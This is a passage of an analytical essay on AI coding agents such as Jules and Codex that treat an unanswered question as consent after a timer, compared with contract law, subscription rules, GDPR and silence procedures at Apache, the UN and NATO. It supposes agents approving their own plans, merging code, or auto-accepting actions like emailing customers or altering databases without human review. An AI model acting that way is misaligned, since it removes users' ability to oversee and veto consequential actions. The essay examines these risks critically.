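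This argument works only if the second person can discard the result. Jules allows this for most mistakes. Each task runs in a new virtual machine, so a bad command damages a temporary copy of the project rather than the user's computer. Jules then returns its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owners can read and merge into the main code or reject. Willison cites Jules and Codex as examples of agents that work this way. He uses Anthropic's equivalent heavily and finds that running everything in a cloud container greatly reduces the risk to any computer he cares about.

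The virtual machine has internet access, however, and Google warns users not to keep passwords or access keys in the repository. If a repository contains a working key for a company's email service, Jules might run a test that emails every customer, and rejecting the pull request afterward would not recall those emails.

Reviewing the finished code doesn't fully replace reviewing the plan, because a reviewer can confirm that the code works without noticing that it solves a slightly different problem from the one the user had in mind. Users who expect to have opinions about the approach can choose Interactive Plan, a mode that Google (2025) introduced that August. In this mode, Jules reads the code and asks clarifying questions before settling on a plan.

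The pull request would protect users much less if Jules could merge it itself. TestingCatalog's *Google tests fully autonomous plan in Jules agent* describes an experimental option in which Jules creates the branch, carries out the plan and merges the pull request without human intervention. In projects that automatically publish whatever is merged into the main branch, code from a plan that nobody read could then reach customers.

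### What the Planning Critic's 9.5% leaves out

In January 2026, Google added a check on plans that users have not read. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that, before Jules runs any code, critiques and refines every plan that does not require human intervention. Jules already had a critic for finished code, which *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* compares to a peer reviewer. Checking the plan too makes sense because a mistake in it is easier to fix before Jules has built anything on it.

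Google reports that the Planning Critic cut task failure rates by 9.5% and made planning slightly slower. It does not give the original failure rate. If the 9.5% is a relative reduction and 20 tasks in 100 failed before, about 18 fail now. If only 4 in 100 failed before, the critic prevents about one failure in every 260 tasks.

It is also unclear what Google counts as a failure. The FAQ describes a failed task as one that Jules retried without success and then marked as failed, often because of a broken setup script or a vague request. If the 9.5% figure uses the same definition, it leaves out tasks that Jules finished but that were not what the user wanted. Those are the failures a person reading the plan would be most likely to prevent. The critic is less able to catch them because it is a second model working from the same vague request, which leaves out part of what the user wanted.

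The figure doesn't compare the critic with a human reviewer, so it can't show that a user loses nothing by letting the timer run out. It also doesn't weight failures by severity, so a critic that prevented many small failures but missed one serious one would still look good.

### Who sets the timer in Codex

In OpenAI's Codex, the model chooses whether to set a timer on each question it asks. It asks through a tool that Rao added to Codex in *Feat: request user input tool*. The model fills in a form with one to three questions, preferably one unless several separate decisions are blocking progress. The host program, which may be OpenAI's own application or another company's product with Codex built in, then shows the questions to the user.

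Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, describes an optional field on this form, `autoResolutionMs`, which sets how many milliseconds must pass before the host program may resolve the question without the user. (Mercer is a pen name of the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells software for connecting agents to other services.) Codex's 60-second timer comes from this field. The host program can ignore the limit, so the same question could close after a minute in one program and stay open all night in another.

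Mercer writes that Codex selects an answer when the countdown ends, but doesn't explain how. It could select the first option on the list or the one the model ranks highest. A user who sees the countdown therefore doesn't know what they are agreeing to by staying silent.

OpenAI offered no setting to turn these timers off as of 31 July 2026, when a request for one was still open on its issue tracker. It is unclear whether OpenAI has added one since. Anthropic made its own 60-second timer optional after two days. A commenter replying to Thariq on Hacker News noted that more of Codex's code is open, so some customers had made their own versions with the missing option.

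Other users can try telling Codex, in a file of standing instructions, to leave the field empty. This works for some, but others report that the countdown still appears. Mercer's more reliable method uses a hook, a script that runs before a tool call goes through. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* documents hooks as a way to check the agent's commands. Mercer's hook deletes the time limit and leaves the question and its options unchanged. To test it, Mercer suggests having Codex ask a harmless question, such as which of two files to read, and waiting 75 seconds.

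Codex sometimes requests permission through the same tool it uses for clarifying questions, so a timer on those questions could also affect permission requests, as in Anthropic's toolkit. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes separate approval messages for commands and file changes. But when an agent wants to take an action with side effects in an outside app, Codex may ask for approval through the question tool, with options such as Accept, Decline and Cancel. OpenAI does not describe a timer on those approvals. A company that writes its own host program would still need to make sure that its rule for closing unanswered questions never selects "Accept".

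In September, OpenAI began testing a tool that lets the agent ask questions without stopping. It replaced one that could send only a single free-text message, and it lets the agent ask several questions at once and suggest answers. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) explains that the agent sends its question, continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and receives the answer in a later turn. Questions that halt the agent remain for choices that hold up everything else. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes the next test version, in which new questions arrive with a countdown that disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing. This is a sensible way to avoid cutting off a user who is still thinking about the answer.

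### When a guess costs less than waiting

Whether an agent should proceed without an answer depends on how likely it is to guess wrong, how much a wrong guess would cost, and how much waiting would cost. If *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the loss from one and *D* is the cost of the delay, then proceeding is cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* < *D*.

Suppose a delay would cost $300 and the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong. Waiting and guessing break even when a wrong guess would cost $300 ÷ 0.2, or $1,500. The agent should proceed if a mistake would cost less than that, and wait if it would cost more.

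| Choice | Cost of a wrong guess | Average loss at 20% error | Error rate at which waiting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to name a function | $60 | $12 | None: a certain mistake costs less than the delay |
| A choice at the break-even point | $1,500 | $300 | 20% |
| Which change to make to a production database | $200,000 | $40,000 | 0.15% |

The agent should pick a name and carry on, because even a wrong name would cost only $60 in rework, compared with $300 for the delay. For the database that customers depend on, the agent should wait unless its chance of a mistake is below about one in 670.

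The rule also explains why Jules can reasonably approve its own plans. A wrong plan costs the user $400: $300 for the lost afternoon and $100 for the time spent reading and rejecting the pull request. Waiting costs only the $300 afternoon, so proceeding is cheaper on average unless the plan has more than a 75% chance of being wrong. Almost any competent agent can stay below that threshold, provided a bad plan does no harm beyond the pull request.

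Giving an agent a safer environment makes more difference than improving the agent. If the Planning Critic's 9.5% reduction applied directly to wrong guesses, it would lower a 20% error rate to 18.1% and raise the break-even cost from $1,500 to about $1,660. Moving the database change to a disposable copy could lower the cost of a mistake from $200,000 to a few hundred dollars.

The harm a mistake does also depends on how soon somebody notices it. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* suggests instructing the agent in automated runs to choose the most conservative interpretation and leave a comment marking the decision. A user can then fix a wrong guess in minutes, whereas without the comment it may go unnoticed until weeks of other work depend on it.

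The cost of waiting depends on how long the user will be away, which nobody knows when the timer runs out. If a six-hour absence costs $300, or $50 an hour, waiting for a user who will return in six minutes would cost only $5. That is less than the $12 average loss from guessing the name, so the agent should then wait even for the name. Leaving the page, which starts the clock in Jules, is somewhat better evidence of a long absence than a minute without typing, though the user may only be checking something in another tab.

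A delay costs less when the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. If five of the six hours' work doesn't depend on the answer, waiting holds up only one hour of work and costs $50. At a 20% error rate, the break-even cost of a wrong guess then falls from $1,500 to $250, so the agent has less reason to guess.

### Why the agent's own estimates are not enough

In Codex, the model in effect supplies the numbers when it decides whether to set a timer. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 20%. It would calculate a break-even cost of $6,000 instead of $1,500. If a mistake would cost $4,000, it would calculate an average loss of $200 and go ahead, although the true average is $800.

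Agents tend to ask about difficult choices, so an agent's overall record is a poor guide to how often it will choose correctly without an answer. Even an agent that gets 95% of its decisions right has a 50% chance of error when it has two options and no information about which the user prefers.

An agent's mistakes about its own error rate matter most for decisions of middling cost. Stopping six hours for a $60 name isn't worthwhile at any error rate. With the database, an agent that thought its error rate was 0.2%, a hundredth of the true figure, would still expect to lose $400 by going ahead, so it would wait.

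A mistake about the size of the loss is more dangerous. An agent that believes it is connected to a test copy of the database may put the loss at $60 when it is $200,000. It would then proceed at any error rate, and the more certain it was of its belief, the less reason it would see to ask. The user might have spotted the problem immediately from the question, but loses that chance if they are away until the timer runs out.

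Even accurate numbers would not settle every case, because an average loss doesn't show whether the worst outcome would ruin the company. With a 0.1% chance of error on the $200,000 database, the average loss is $200, so under the rule the agent would proceed to avoid a $300 delay. A company with thousands of databases might accept that risk, but a small firm that would go out of business if it lost its only database probably would not, and it would be right to keep a person in charge of the decision.

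The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. The user gains when the work finishes sooner, but a colleague may have to review a bad pull request, and the firm's customers may lose their records. The company that sets the timer may bear none of these losses, but it hears from users whose jobs have stalled. A user who chooses a timer accepts some of the risk for themselves, but can't accept it for customers who don't know the agent exists.

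Mercer offers a simpler instruction that requires no estimates from the agent. If the user is away, Codex may choose the narrowest option for read-only research. It must stop and wait before writing data, sending messages outside, making purchases, changing permissions, deleting anything or expanding the task. Some release platforms go further and refuse the request if no answer comes. Taken literally, Mercer's list would also stop Jules from writing code in its own virtual machine, which is harmless. A coding agent could instead stop before the first action that rejecting the pull request would not undo, such as sending an email or changing a live database.

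## Subscriptions that renew unless cancelled

A company that keeps charging customers until they cancel is also treating silence as consent. Courts and regulators dealt with this practice long before AI agents existed, and economists have estimated how many of the customers who don't cancel still want what they are paying for.

### The uncle's letter about a horse

In contract law, a person who ignores an offer has generally not accepted it. The leading English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, from 1862. Paul Felthouse thought he had bought a horse from his nephew for £30, while the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). The uncle wrote to suggest splitting the difference, and added that "if I hear no more about him" he would consider the horse his at £30 15s.

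The nephew never replied, though he did tell Bindley, an auctioneer, not to sell the horse. Bindley sold it by mistake. As Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley* explains, the uncle then sued Bindley for conversion (treating another person's property as one's own) and could win only if he already owned the horse. He lost because the nephew had not agreed to anything, and the uncle could not create a sale by announcing that silence would count as acceptance.

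The uncle had probably guessed correctly, since the nephew told Bindley to keep the horse out of the auction. Lawyers have since questioned the result because that instruction could itself count as acceptance. But the rule behind the case protects people from having to turn down every offer they receive. An offeree generally has a right not to reply, as Williston wrote in *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, part of a standard treatise on American contract law.

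The message from a coding agent with a timer is much like the uncle's letter, because the agent will take the matter as settled if the user does not answer within a minute.

US law recognises some exceptions to the rule that silence is not acceptance. Lawyers usually cite section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) lists three situations in which silence can count as acceptance under that section. One is when someone takes the benefit of a service they could have refused and has reason to know that the provider expected payment. A homeowner who watches a carpenter mend the porch, and says nothing until the bill arrives, may have to pay it.

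Silence can also count as consent if past dealings make it reasonable to expect an objection from a side that doesn't agree. Suppose a stationer has sent an office a box of paper every month for years, and the office has always called when it didn't want one. If the office neither calls nor returns the next box, the stationer has good reason to think the office wants the paper.

The remaining exception applies when an offer invites acceptance by silence and the person receiving it stays silent, intending to accept. The uncle might have won under it, but it is hard to rely on because the person making the offer can't see what the other person intends. In *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, Williston points out that silence can have many causes and remains ambiguous even when the offer states that no reply will count as a yes.

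### Four kinds of negative option

A seller can avoid the problem in *Felthouse* by having the customer agree at the start that later silence will count as acceptance. Most negative options work this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, divides negative options into four kinds in its March notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

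| Kind | Example | What happens if the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prenotification plan | A club that announces a new book each month | The seller sends the book and charges for it |
| Continuity plan | Bottled water deliveries | The deliveries and charges continue |
| Automatic renewal | A magazine subscription | The subscription starts another term when it expires |
| Free-to-pay conversion | A free or very cheap trial | The seller begins charging the full price |

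Many customers like these arrangements. Somebody who drinks bottled water every day doesn't want to reorder it every week, and the FTC accepts that negative options can bring substantial benefits to both sellers and customers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, reports that trials cause the most complaints because the price can rise steeply when they end. In January the FTC alleged that JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service, had advertised access for $1 to $5 and then charged up to $125 a month.

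Some sellers have billed customers for a service without first getting their agreement. On 1 January 1995, Canadian cable companies added a package of specialty channels to their customers' line-ups and billed for it by default. The customers had agreed to pay for cable television, but not to let the company add to the bill whenever they failed to object. Canada banned the practice in 1999.

### What US law requires before silence can count

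The main US statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010 after a Senate investigation into three companies, Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty. These companies offered people membership of discount clubs just after they bought something from another online shop. The shop passed on the customer's card number, so a person could start paying for a club without giving it the number. Rijo puts the revenue from this practice at more than $1 billion. Between 2006 and 2008, customers made 1.4 million requests to have such charges reversed.

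Under ROSCA, an online seller must do three things before it can charge for a negative option:

1. disclose all the important terms clearly, before it takes the customer's billing information;
2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging the account;
3. provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

Congress also banned shops from passing card details to other sellers for this purpose. A seller that makes an offer right after another shop's sale must get the full account number from the customer, who must also take a further action to show consent. Permission to charge a card for a pair of shoes therefore doesn't extend to another seller's club membership offered on the next page.

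ROSCA does not require the seller to ask for consent again, so a customer who gave informed consent once can be charged for years, as long as there is an easy way to cancel. Visa and Mastercard partly fill this gap with rules for merchants. According to Rijo, Visa requires merchants offering trials to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, and Mastercard requires a receipt with cancellation instructions after every billing.

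A 1973 FTC rule goes further for prenotification plans, such as book clubs. Members must have at least ten days to reject each selection. If they get less time, the seller must give credit for a returned book and cover the postage. The rule applies only to prenotification plans for goods, and FTC staff put the number of sellers still using them at 25.

### The rule that a court annulled

In October 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to extend the 1973 rule to every kind of negative option in every medium. The press called the extended rule "click-to-cancel" because it required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A requirement more relevant to silence was that sellers obtain "unambiguously affirmative consent" to the negative option separately from the rest of the transaction, according to *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the 2025 Eighth Circuit judgment that annulled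 the rule. Clicking "Buy" on a page that mentioned renewal in passing would not have counted as consent to the renewal.

The court annulled the rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before the final deadline for businesses to comply. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives when it proposes a rule change that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC skipped the analysis because it had estimated that this change would have a smaller effect.

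That estimate was hard to defend. The FTC thought that 106,000 businesses offered negative options, so the total would reach $100 million if each spent about $943 on complying. An administrative law judge calculated that, even at the lowest professional rates, this would pay for less than 23 hours of help from people such as lawyers and web developers. The judge also found the FTC's case contradictory, because if almost every business already followed the proposed rules, as the low estimate implied, the abuses could hardly be as widespread as the FTC claimed.

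The judgment brought back the 1973 rule and left ROSCA untouched. On 11 March 2026 the FTC started the rulemaking again with a notice that contained no draft rule. It asked for evidence, and also whether a new rule is needed or whether educating people and enforcing existing law would be enough, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) explains. Comments closed on 13 April. The FTC could then propose a rule, propose specific amendments or take no further action, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It does not seem to have acted since.

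Complaints to the FTC about negative options have risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some local governments have introduced their own rules. *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reported in early September that from 1 October New York City would require businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

### Amazon Prime

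Without a broader rule, the FTC has mostly relied on ROSCA, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026). In its largest case, filed in June 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The FTC described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

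On 17 September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms. The two sides settled eight days later, shortly after the trial began. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also agreed to show a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling easier.

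Nobody could establish what millions of people had intended when they clicked through a checkout page years earlier, so the settlement based refunds on their later behaviour. Amazon would automatically refund up to $51 to people who had joined through certain pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Their low use of Prime was better evidence of what they wanted than their failure to cancel.

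### Inactivity under EU data protection law

A company in the European Union that relies on people's consent to use their personal data can't infer that consent from silence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, reads: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent."

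In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery, had shown entrants a ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that would track their browsing for advertisers. Anyone who objected could untick it. Planet49 had no way of telling whether a person who left the tick in place had agreed, skipped the text or never noticed the box.

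The same doubt arises when an agent highlights its recommended option and starts a countdown. If the user does nothing, the program selects that option, which the user may never have seen.

Renewing subscriptions are a matter for contract and consumer law, and the GDPR does not outlaw them. The GDPR also sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent, on the basis of its own legitimate interests. The company must then be able to justify the use, and people have a right to object. In practice a person may have to speak up to stop the company, much as with a negative option, but the company cannot claim that the person agreed. An agent that goes ahead without an answer could likewise record that it relied on a setting or on its own judgment, not that the user approved.

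### What happened when payment cards were replaced

A monthly payment doesn't show whether a subscriber is content with the service or has forgotten about it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) distinguishes the two using cases where a payment card expires or gets lost. The subscriber then usually has to give the company new card details, so for a short time doing nothing ends the subscription instead of extending it.

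Einav and colleagues used records from a large US card network to study ten popular services, which they could not name, in areas such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions held by people who received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around the time of a card replacement.

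A new card could have caused this drop in other ways. People might have spent less on everything while they waited for it, but spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after the replacement, so the disruption was probably brief. Some people may also have moved a subscription to a different card account, which would look like a cancellation in the records.

To estimate how much money comes from inattention, Einav and colleagues built a model in which each subscriber has a probability *λ* of paying attention in any given month. An attentive subscriber cancels if the service is worth less to them than its price. An inattentive one keeps paying. If a person no longer wants the service and doesn't change their mind, the chance that they are still paying after *n* months is

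(1 − *λ*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The average estimate of *λ* was 0.18. At that level, 30% of the people who want to leave are still paying six months later. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, *λ* was 0.045, which means 76% are still paying after six months.

Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% compared with what they would have earned if subscribers had always paid attention, but the effect varied widely between services. At one service, the average affected subscriber stayed for 23.8 months, compared with 20.4 under full attention. At another, the average affected subscriber stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9, so most of what those subscribers paid was for months they did not want.

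Some people remember a subscription but put off the nuisance of cancelling it, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation. A second version of the model, based entirely on that nuisance, fits the data nearly as well and gives an average increase of about 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger cause, but call their evidence for this circumstantial.

These estimates also indicate that a seller learns little from a month's silence. Suppose 10 out of 100 subscribers no longer want a service. If 18% of them notice in a given month, about two cancel, leaving 98 subscribers, of whom eight don't want the service. A month without a cancellation therefore lowers the chance that a given subscriber is unwilling only from 10% to just over 8%.

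### Readers who saw the renewal coming

Einav and colleagues studied people who had already subscribed, and estimated revenue by assuming that the same people would have signed up whatever the terms. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested that assumption in an experiment with a large European newspaper.

Between May and August 2018, the newspaper showed trial offers to about 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall. Half of the offers in the design, assigned at random, turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, while the others ended unless the reader chose to renew. The trials also varied at random in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). The full subscription cost €34.99 a month after an introductory rate. Miller and colleagues tracked subscriptions until April 2020. They left one of the eight groups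 out of the main analysis because a technical error let its readers sign up without giving payment details.

Readers were wary of offers that renewed automatically. During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed in the group given these offers than in the group whose offers ended automatically. But for several months afterwards, the newspaper had more active subscriptions in the renewing group because many subscribers did not cancel. They hardly used the website, which suggests they were not staying for the journalism. The renewing group's lead in subscriptions disappeared after about a year and then reversed. Over the whole period, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed in the renewing group than in the other.

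Miller and colleagues estimate that between 35% and 55% of readers would promptly cancel an unwanted subscription. The rest had an 81% to 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. Einav and colleagues' average attention probability of 0.18 implies a similar rate, 82%, although the two studies used very different methods. But between 83% and 92% of the forgetful readers knew they were forgetful, and they avoided the renewing offer unless the trial was worth the risk of paying for longer than they wanted.

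This did not clearly cost the newspaper money. It still collected about 2.5 cents more from each reader who saw a renewing offer, although by the sixteenth month the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment involved only one newspaper, and its readers had to telephone, write or fill in a contact form to cancel. Readers might have minded automatic renewal less if they could have cancelled with a click.

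Among people who took a trial and stayed for at least one paid month, conversion was 1,200% higher with automatic renewal. A manager could easily have misread this result, because it leaves out everyone the renewing offer had put off and those who turned down the trial but later bought a different subscription. A company could make the same mistake if it judges an agent's timer by asking the people who still use it.

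### Opting in to a default and being placed in one

The newspaper's readers could protect themselves because they saw the terms before they signed up. The Canadian cable customers could not, and neither could most Claude Code users when Anthropic switched on its timer without announcing it. A lawful renewal requires an earlier, express agreement that silence will count as consent. Users have made no such agreement when the maker switches on a timer, even if most of them would have been happy with the result. Similarly, the uncle in *Felthouse* had no contract, although he was probably right about what his nephew wanted.

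Users can supply the missing agreement by choosing the timer themselves, as they now can in Claude Code, and members of a group can supply it by adopting a rule that silence counts as consent. How the agent's maker asks users to agree also matters. A sentence about timeouts in the terms of service would resemble the passing mention of renewal on a checkout page, which the FTC's annulled rule would not have accepted. A separate question during setup, stating how long the agent will wait and what it will then do, would come much closer to the express informed consent that ROSCA requires.

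Even a user who opts in knows less about what they are agreeing to than a subscriber does. A subscriber can know the amount and date of the next charge, while the user of a background agent agrees to let it treat silence as an answer to questions that nobody has thought of yet, some trivial and some important.

The book club is a better model than the magazine here, because each month's book is also a new choice. Members know the next selection will be a book, they receive notice of it, and they have ten days to refuse it. A timer could have similar limits. For example, a user might agree that after an hour without an answer, the agent may choose names, page layouts and the order of its tests, but not which database to change.

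It also matters whether the person had a chance to object. A homeowner who watched the carpenter at work is in a different position from one who came back from holiday to find a mended porch and a bill. A user who scrolls through an agent's work without interrupting has given some sign of being content with it, but a user who has closed the laptop has given none. In Einav and colleagues' model, that second user's *λ* is zero, and the chance that they object is the same as it was before the agent asked.

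But the studies can't be used to estimate a figure for agents, because people may overlook a charge on a card statement for months and still answer a message on their phone within minutes. A company that makes agents could measure this directly by recording how often users who eventually answer a question reject what the agent would have done at the timeout.

### Who gains when nobody answers

A subscription seller earns money every month that a customer forgets to cancel, so it has a reason to make the terms and the way to cancel hard to find. Much of consumer law in this area exists to counter that incentive. The maker of an agent, by contrast, usually wants the user to come back and find the work they asked for finished. An agent that carries on without an answer may save its user an afternoon, while a lapse in cancelling a forgotten subscription gives the customer nothing. This is a good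 reason not to apply subscription rules to every question an agent asks.

The maker and the user may both want the work finished, but their interests still differ in places. A maker that charges by usage earns more when the agent keeps working, and some Cursor users found that a question they had never answered used up part of their monthly allowance. A maker can also win customers by advertising an agent that runs for hours without interruption, while the user bears the consequences if the agent guesses wrong.

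Neither body of law, as written, covers an agent's questions to its own user. ROSCA covers charges for goods and services sold online, so it could apply to the agent's monthly fee. It does not apply when the agent asks whether to deploy a website to staging or production, because the agent isn't selling anything. The GDPR's rule on silence applies when a company relies on consent to use personal data.

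Mistakes about subscriptions are also easier to correct. Amazon could send $51 to a person who had never wanted Prime, but a refund can't restore a deleted database. Consumer law can therefore treat silence as consent and correct some of the errors afterwards.

Like a subscription, an opt-in timer also runs until somebody turns it off. A user might switch on a five-minute timer in spring for a hobby project and forget about it by autumn, when the same agent is working on the company's accounts. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose again every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers get from inattention. A timer setting could also lapse periodically, and the agent would go back to waiting for answers unless the user renewed it.

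## Lazy consensus at Apache and the silence procedure in diplomacy

The members of a group can agree on a rule that silence counts as a yes, though the uncle in *Felthouse* could not decide this on his own. Some volunteer programmers have adopted such a rule to keep their work moving, and diplomats use a similar one to make decisions without a meeting.

### Lazy consensus

The Apache Software Foundation is a non-profit organisation that supports free software projects. Its volunteers do much of their work by lazy consensus. A developer who isn't sure that the others will like a plan describes it in an email to the project's development list and says that work will start in 72 hours unless somebody objects. The foundation recommends 72 hours because members are busy and live in different time zones. DataLad, another software project, allows at least 96 hours, according to its *Decision making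 process*.

Anyone who objects should give a reason. If the plan is to change the code, a qualified voter can veto it, and nobody can overrule the veto. A veto is valid only with a technical justification, such as a security hole the change would open. A code change normally needs three votes in favour and no veto. Under lazy consensus, the developer doesn't have to find three supporters, but a veto can still block the change.

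Developers who are confident that the community will agree often make a change without waiting, then undo it if somebody has a valid objection. Undoing it is easy because the project's version control system keeps every earlier version of the code. Apache calls this policy commit-then-review and acknowledges in its glossary that it may let more bugs through than reviewing each change first.

Some decisions need a counted vote. A release, the packaged version that the public downloads, needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against. The Apache Software Foundation counts only explicit votes, so even the person preparing the release must cast a vote to be counted. Projects also vote on new committers, the people allowed to change the code directly. Projects that review every change before adding it to the code cannot use lazy consensus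 for those changes.

The Foundation mentions legal and procedural reasons for holding votes, but there is also a practical one. A developer can remove a bad change from the project's code but can't take a bad release back from everyone who has installed it.

### The UN General Assembly in 2020

Under a silence procedure, an official sends every member a draft decision with a deadline, and the body adopts the draft unless a member objects in time. The 193-member UN General Assembly turned to this method when the pandemic closed its headquarters in March 2020. Its *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) allowed the Assembly's President to circulate drafts for at least 72 hours. Global Policy Forum's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) explains that this gave ambassadors time to consult their governments.

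According to the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the President's letter gave the exact deadline and included the English text and any available cost information. The draft was normally available in all the official languages. A state could object by emailing a letter, and one objection was enough to block adoption. The President could then refer the draft to its sponsors or others for more talks. A revised draft went through the procedure again, with another 72 hours for objections, so a state's silence on one text did not count as consent to the next.

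The Assembly adopted this procedure by silence too. The President proposed it on 24 March, nobody objected by noon on 27 March, and it took effect a minute later. The members had not yet formally agreed that their silence would bind them, but the President had consulted them first, and they had already used a version of the method to reach agreement informally, according to IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic*. The procedure would also have lapsed at the end of May if the members had not renewed it.

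In April the Assembly used the silence procedure to adopt two resolutions on COVID-19. The second, a Mexican proposal on access to medicines and vaccines, had 179 co-sponsors, so the Assembly relied on the silence of only 14 states. A Russian draft failed because the European Union, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States objected. The members had extra time to settle their differences but did not.

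### Three NATO members break silence

NATO regularly uses a silence procedure. In February 2003 the United States was preparing for a possible war in Iraq and wanted NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. Sixteen of the 19 members agreed. The other three, France, Germany and Belgium, accepted that NATO must defend Turkey but thought that early military steps could harm the UN's efforts to find a peaceful solution.

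On Thursday 6 February 2003, NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, put the plans to protect Turkey under silence until the following Monday, according to NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003). The deadline was 11am. The Independent called Robertson's decision to force the issue a gamble. France, Germany and Belgium sent formal letters of objection, so the planning did not begin.

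Turkey responded by invoking Article 4 of NATO's treaty, under which members consult when one of them feels threatened. RFE/RL (2003), a US-funded broadcaster, reported that the United States gave the three objectors 24 hours to drop their objections and warned that they were "gambling with the alliance's future". They refused. On 16 February, with every member's agreement, NATO moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Germany and Belgium gave way after a day of talks, and on 19 February the committee authorised measures to protect Turkey.

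The three had already argued against the plans in person, so Robertson did not need the procedure to find out whether anyone objected. The deadline forced them either to object formally or to let the planning begin. If they had stayed silent, NATO could have concluded that they had yielded to pressure, but not that they agreed.

### When silence carries information

How much a group learns from silence depends on whether people who object are likely to say so. Let *q* be the chance, before the deadline, that a member objects to a proposal, and *d* the chance that an objecting member speaks up in time. If the member says nothing, the chance that they object is

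*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

Suppose *q* is 20%. If 95% of objectors would speak up in time, silence lowers the chance of a hidden objection to about 1%. If only 5% would, the chance stays above 19%.

At Apache and the UN, five conditions make silence informative:

1. Every member knows beforehand that silence will count as a yes.
2. The notice reaches people who are expected to read it.
3. The period suits their working week.
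4. Objecting is cheap.
5. One objection stops the matter.

The first four make objectors more likely to speak up in time. The fifth gives them a reason to object, since people who expect the majority to overrule them may keep quiet.

A group also has more people who might notice a fault. Suppose each of ten developers has a 30% chance of reading a proposal in time and spotting the fault. If they read it independently, the chance that all ten miss the fault is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, compared with 70% for one developer. The advantage shrinks if each developer leaves the reading to the others, so Apache asks everyone who cares about a project to watch the work as it happens.

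### Unread drafts, reluctant objectors and hidden doubts

The second and third conditions are hard for small delegations to meet. *Who cares about the UN General Assembly* reports that some countries send hundreds of people to the Assembly's sessions and others only a handful. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2025) recommends that states submit fewer and shorter resolutions. That advice concerned the Assembly's work in general, but a heavy reading load does more harm under a silence procedure, because a delegation that misses the deadline has agreed to the text, whereas one that misses a vote is only absent.

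Apache has a milder version of this problem. MEDLab's *Lazy consensus* says the method lets a group govern itself with less effort, but warns that it favours some participants' voices over others. People with time to follow the mailing list are presumably among those who benefit.

One answer is to treat silence as consent only where disagreement is unlikely. When the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a similar procedure in April 2020, the Philippines supported it, but only for procedural questions and matters that already had clear consensus. It thought anything that needed negotiation should wait until delegates could meet. This limit would have protected a delegation that missed a draft, because the delegation would probably have agreed anyway, but it would also have delayed some urgent decisions.

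Objecting can also be politically difficult, even when it takes only an email. *The United Nations principal political organs and the universal pandemic* (Nesi, 2020) criticises the Assembly's procedure as "take it or leave it", since a state could not propose an amendment without blocking the whole text. A state that objected almost alone would carry a heavy political burden. In the NATO case, according to the Egmont Institute's *Staying on Course*, France, Germany and Belgium had done something that is "not done", and people soon called them the "three rebels".

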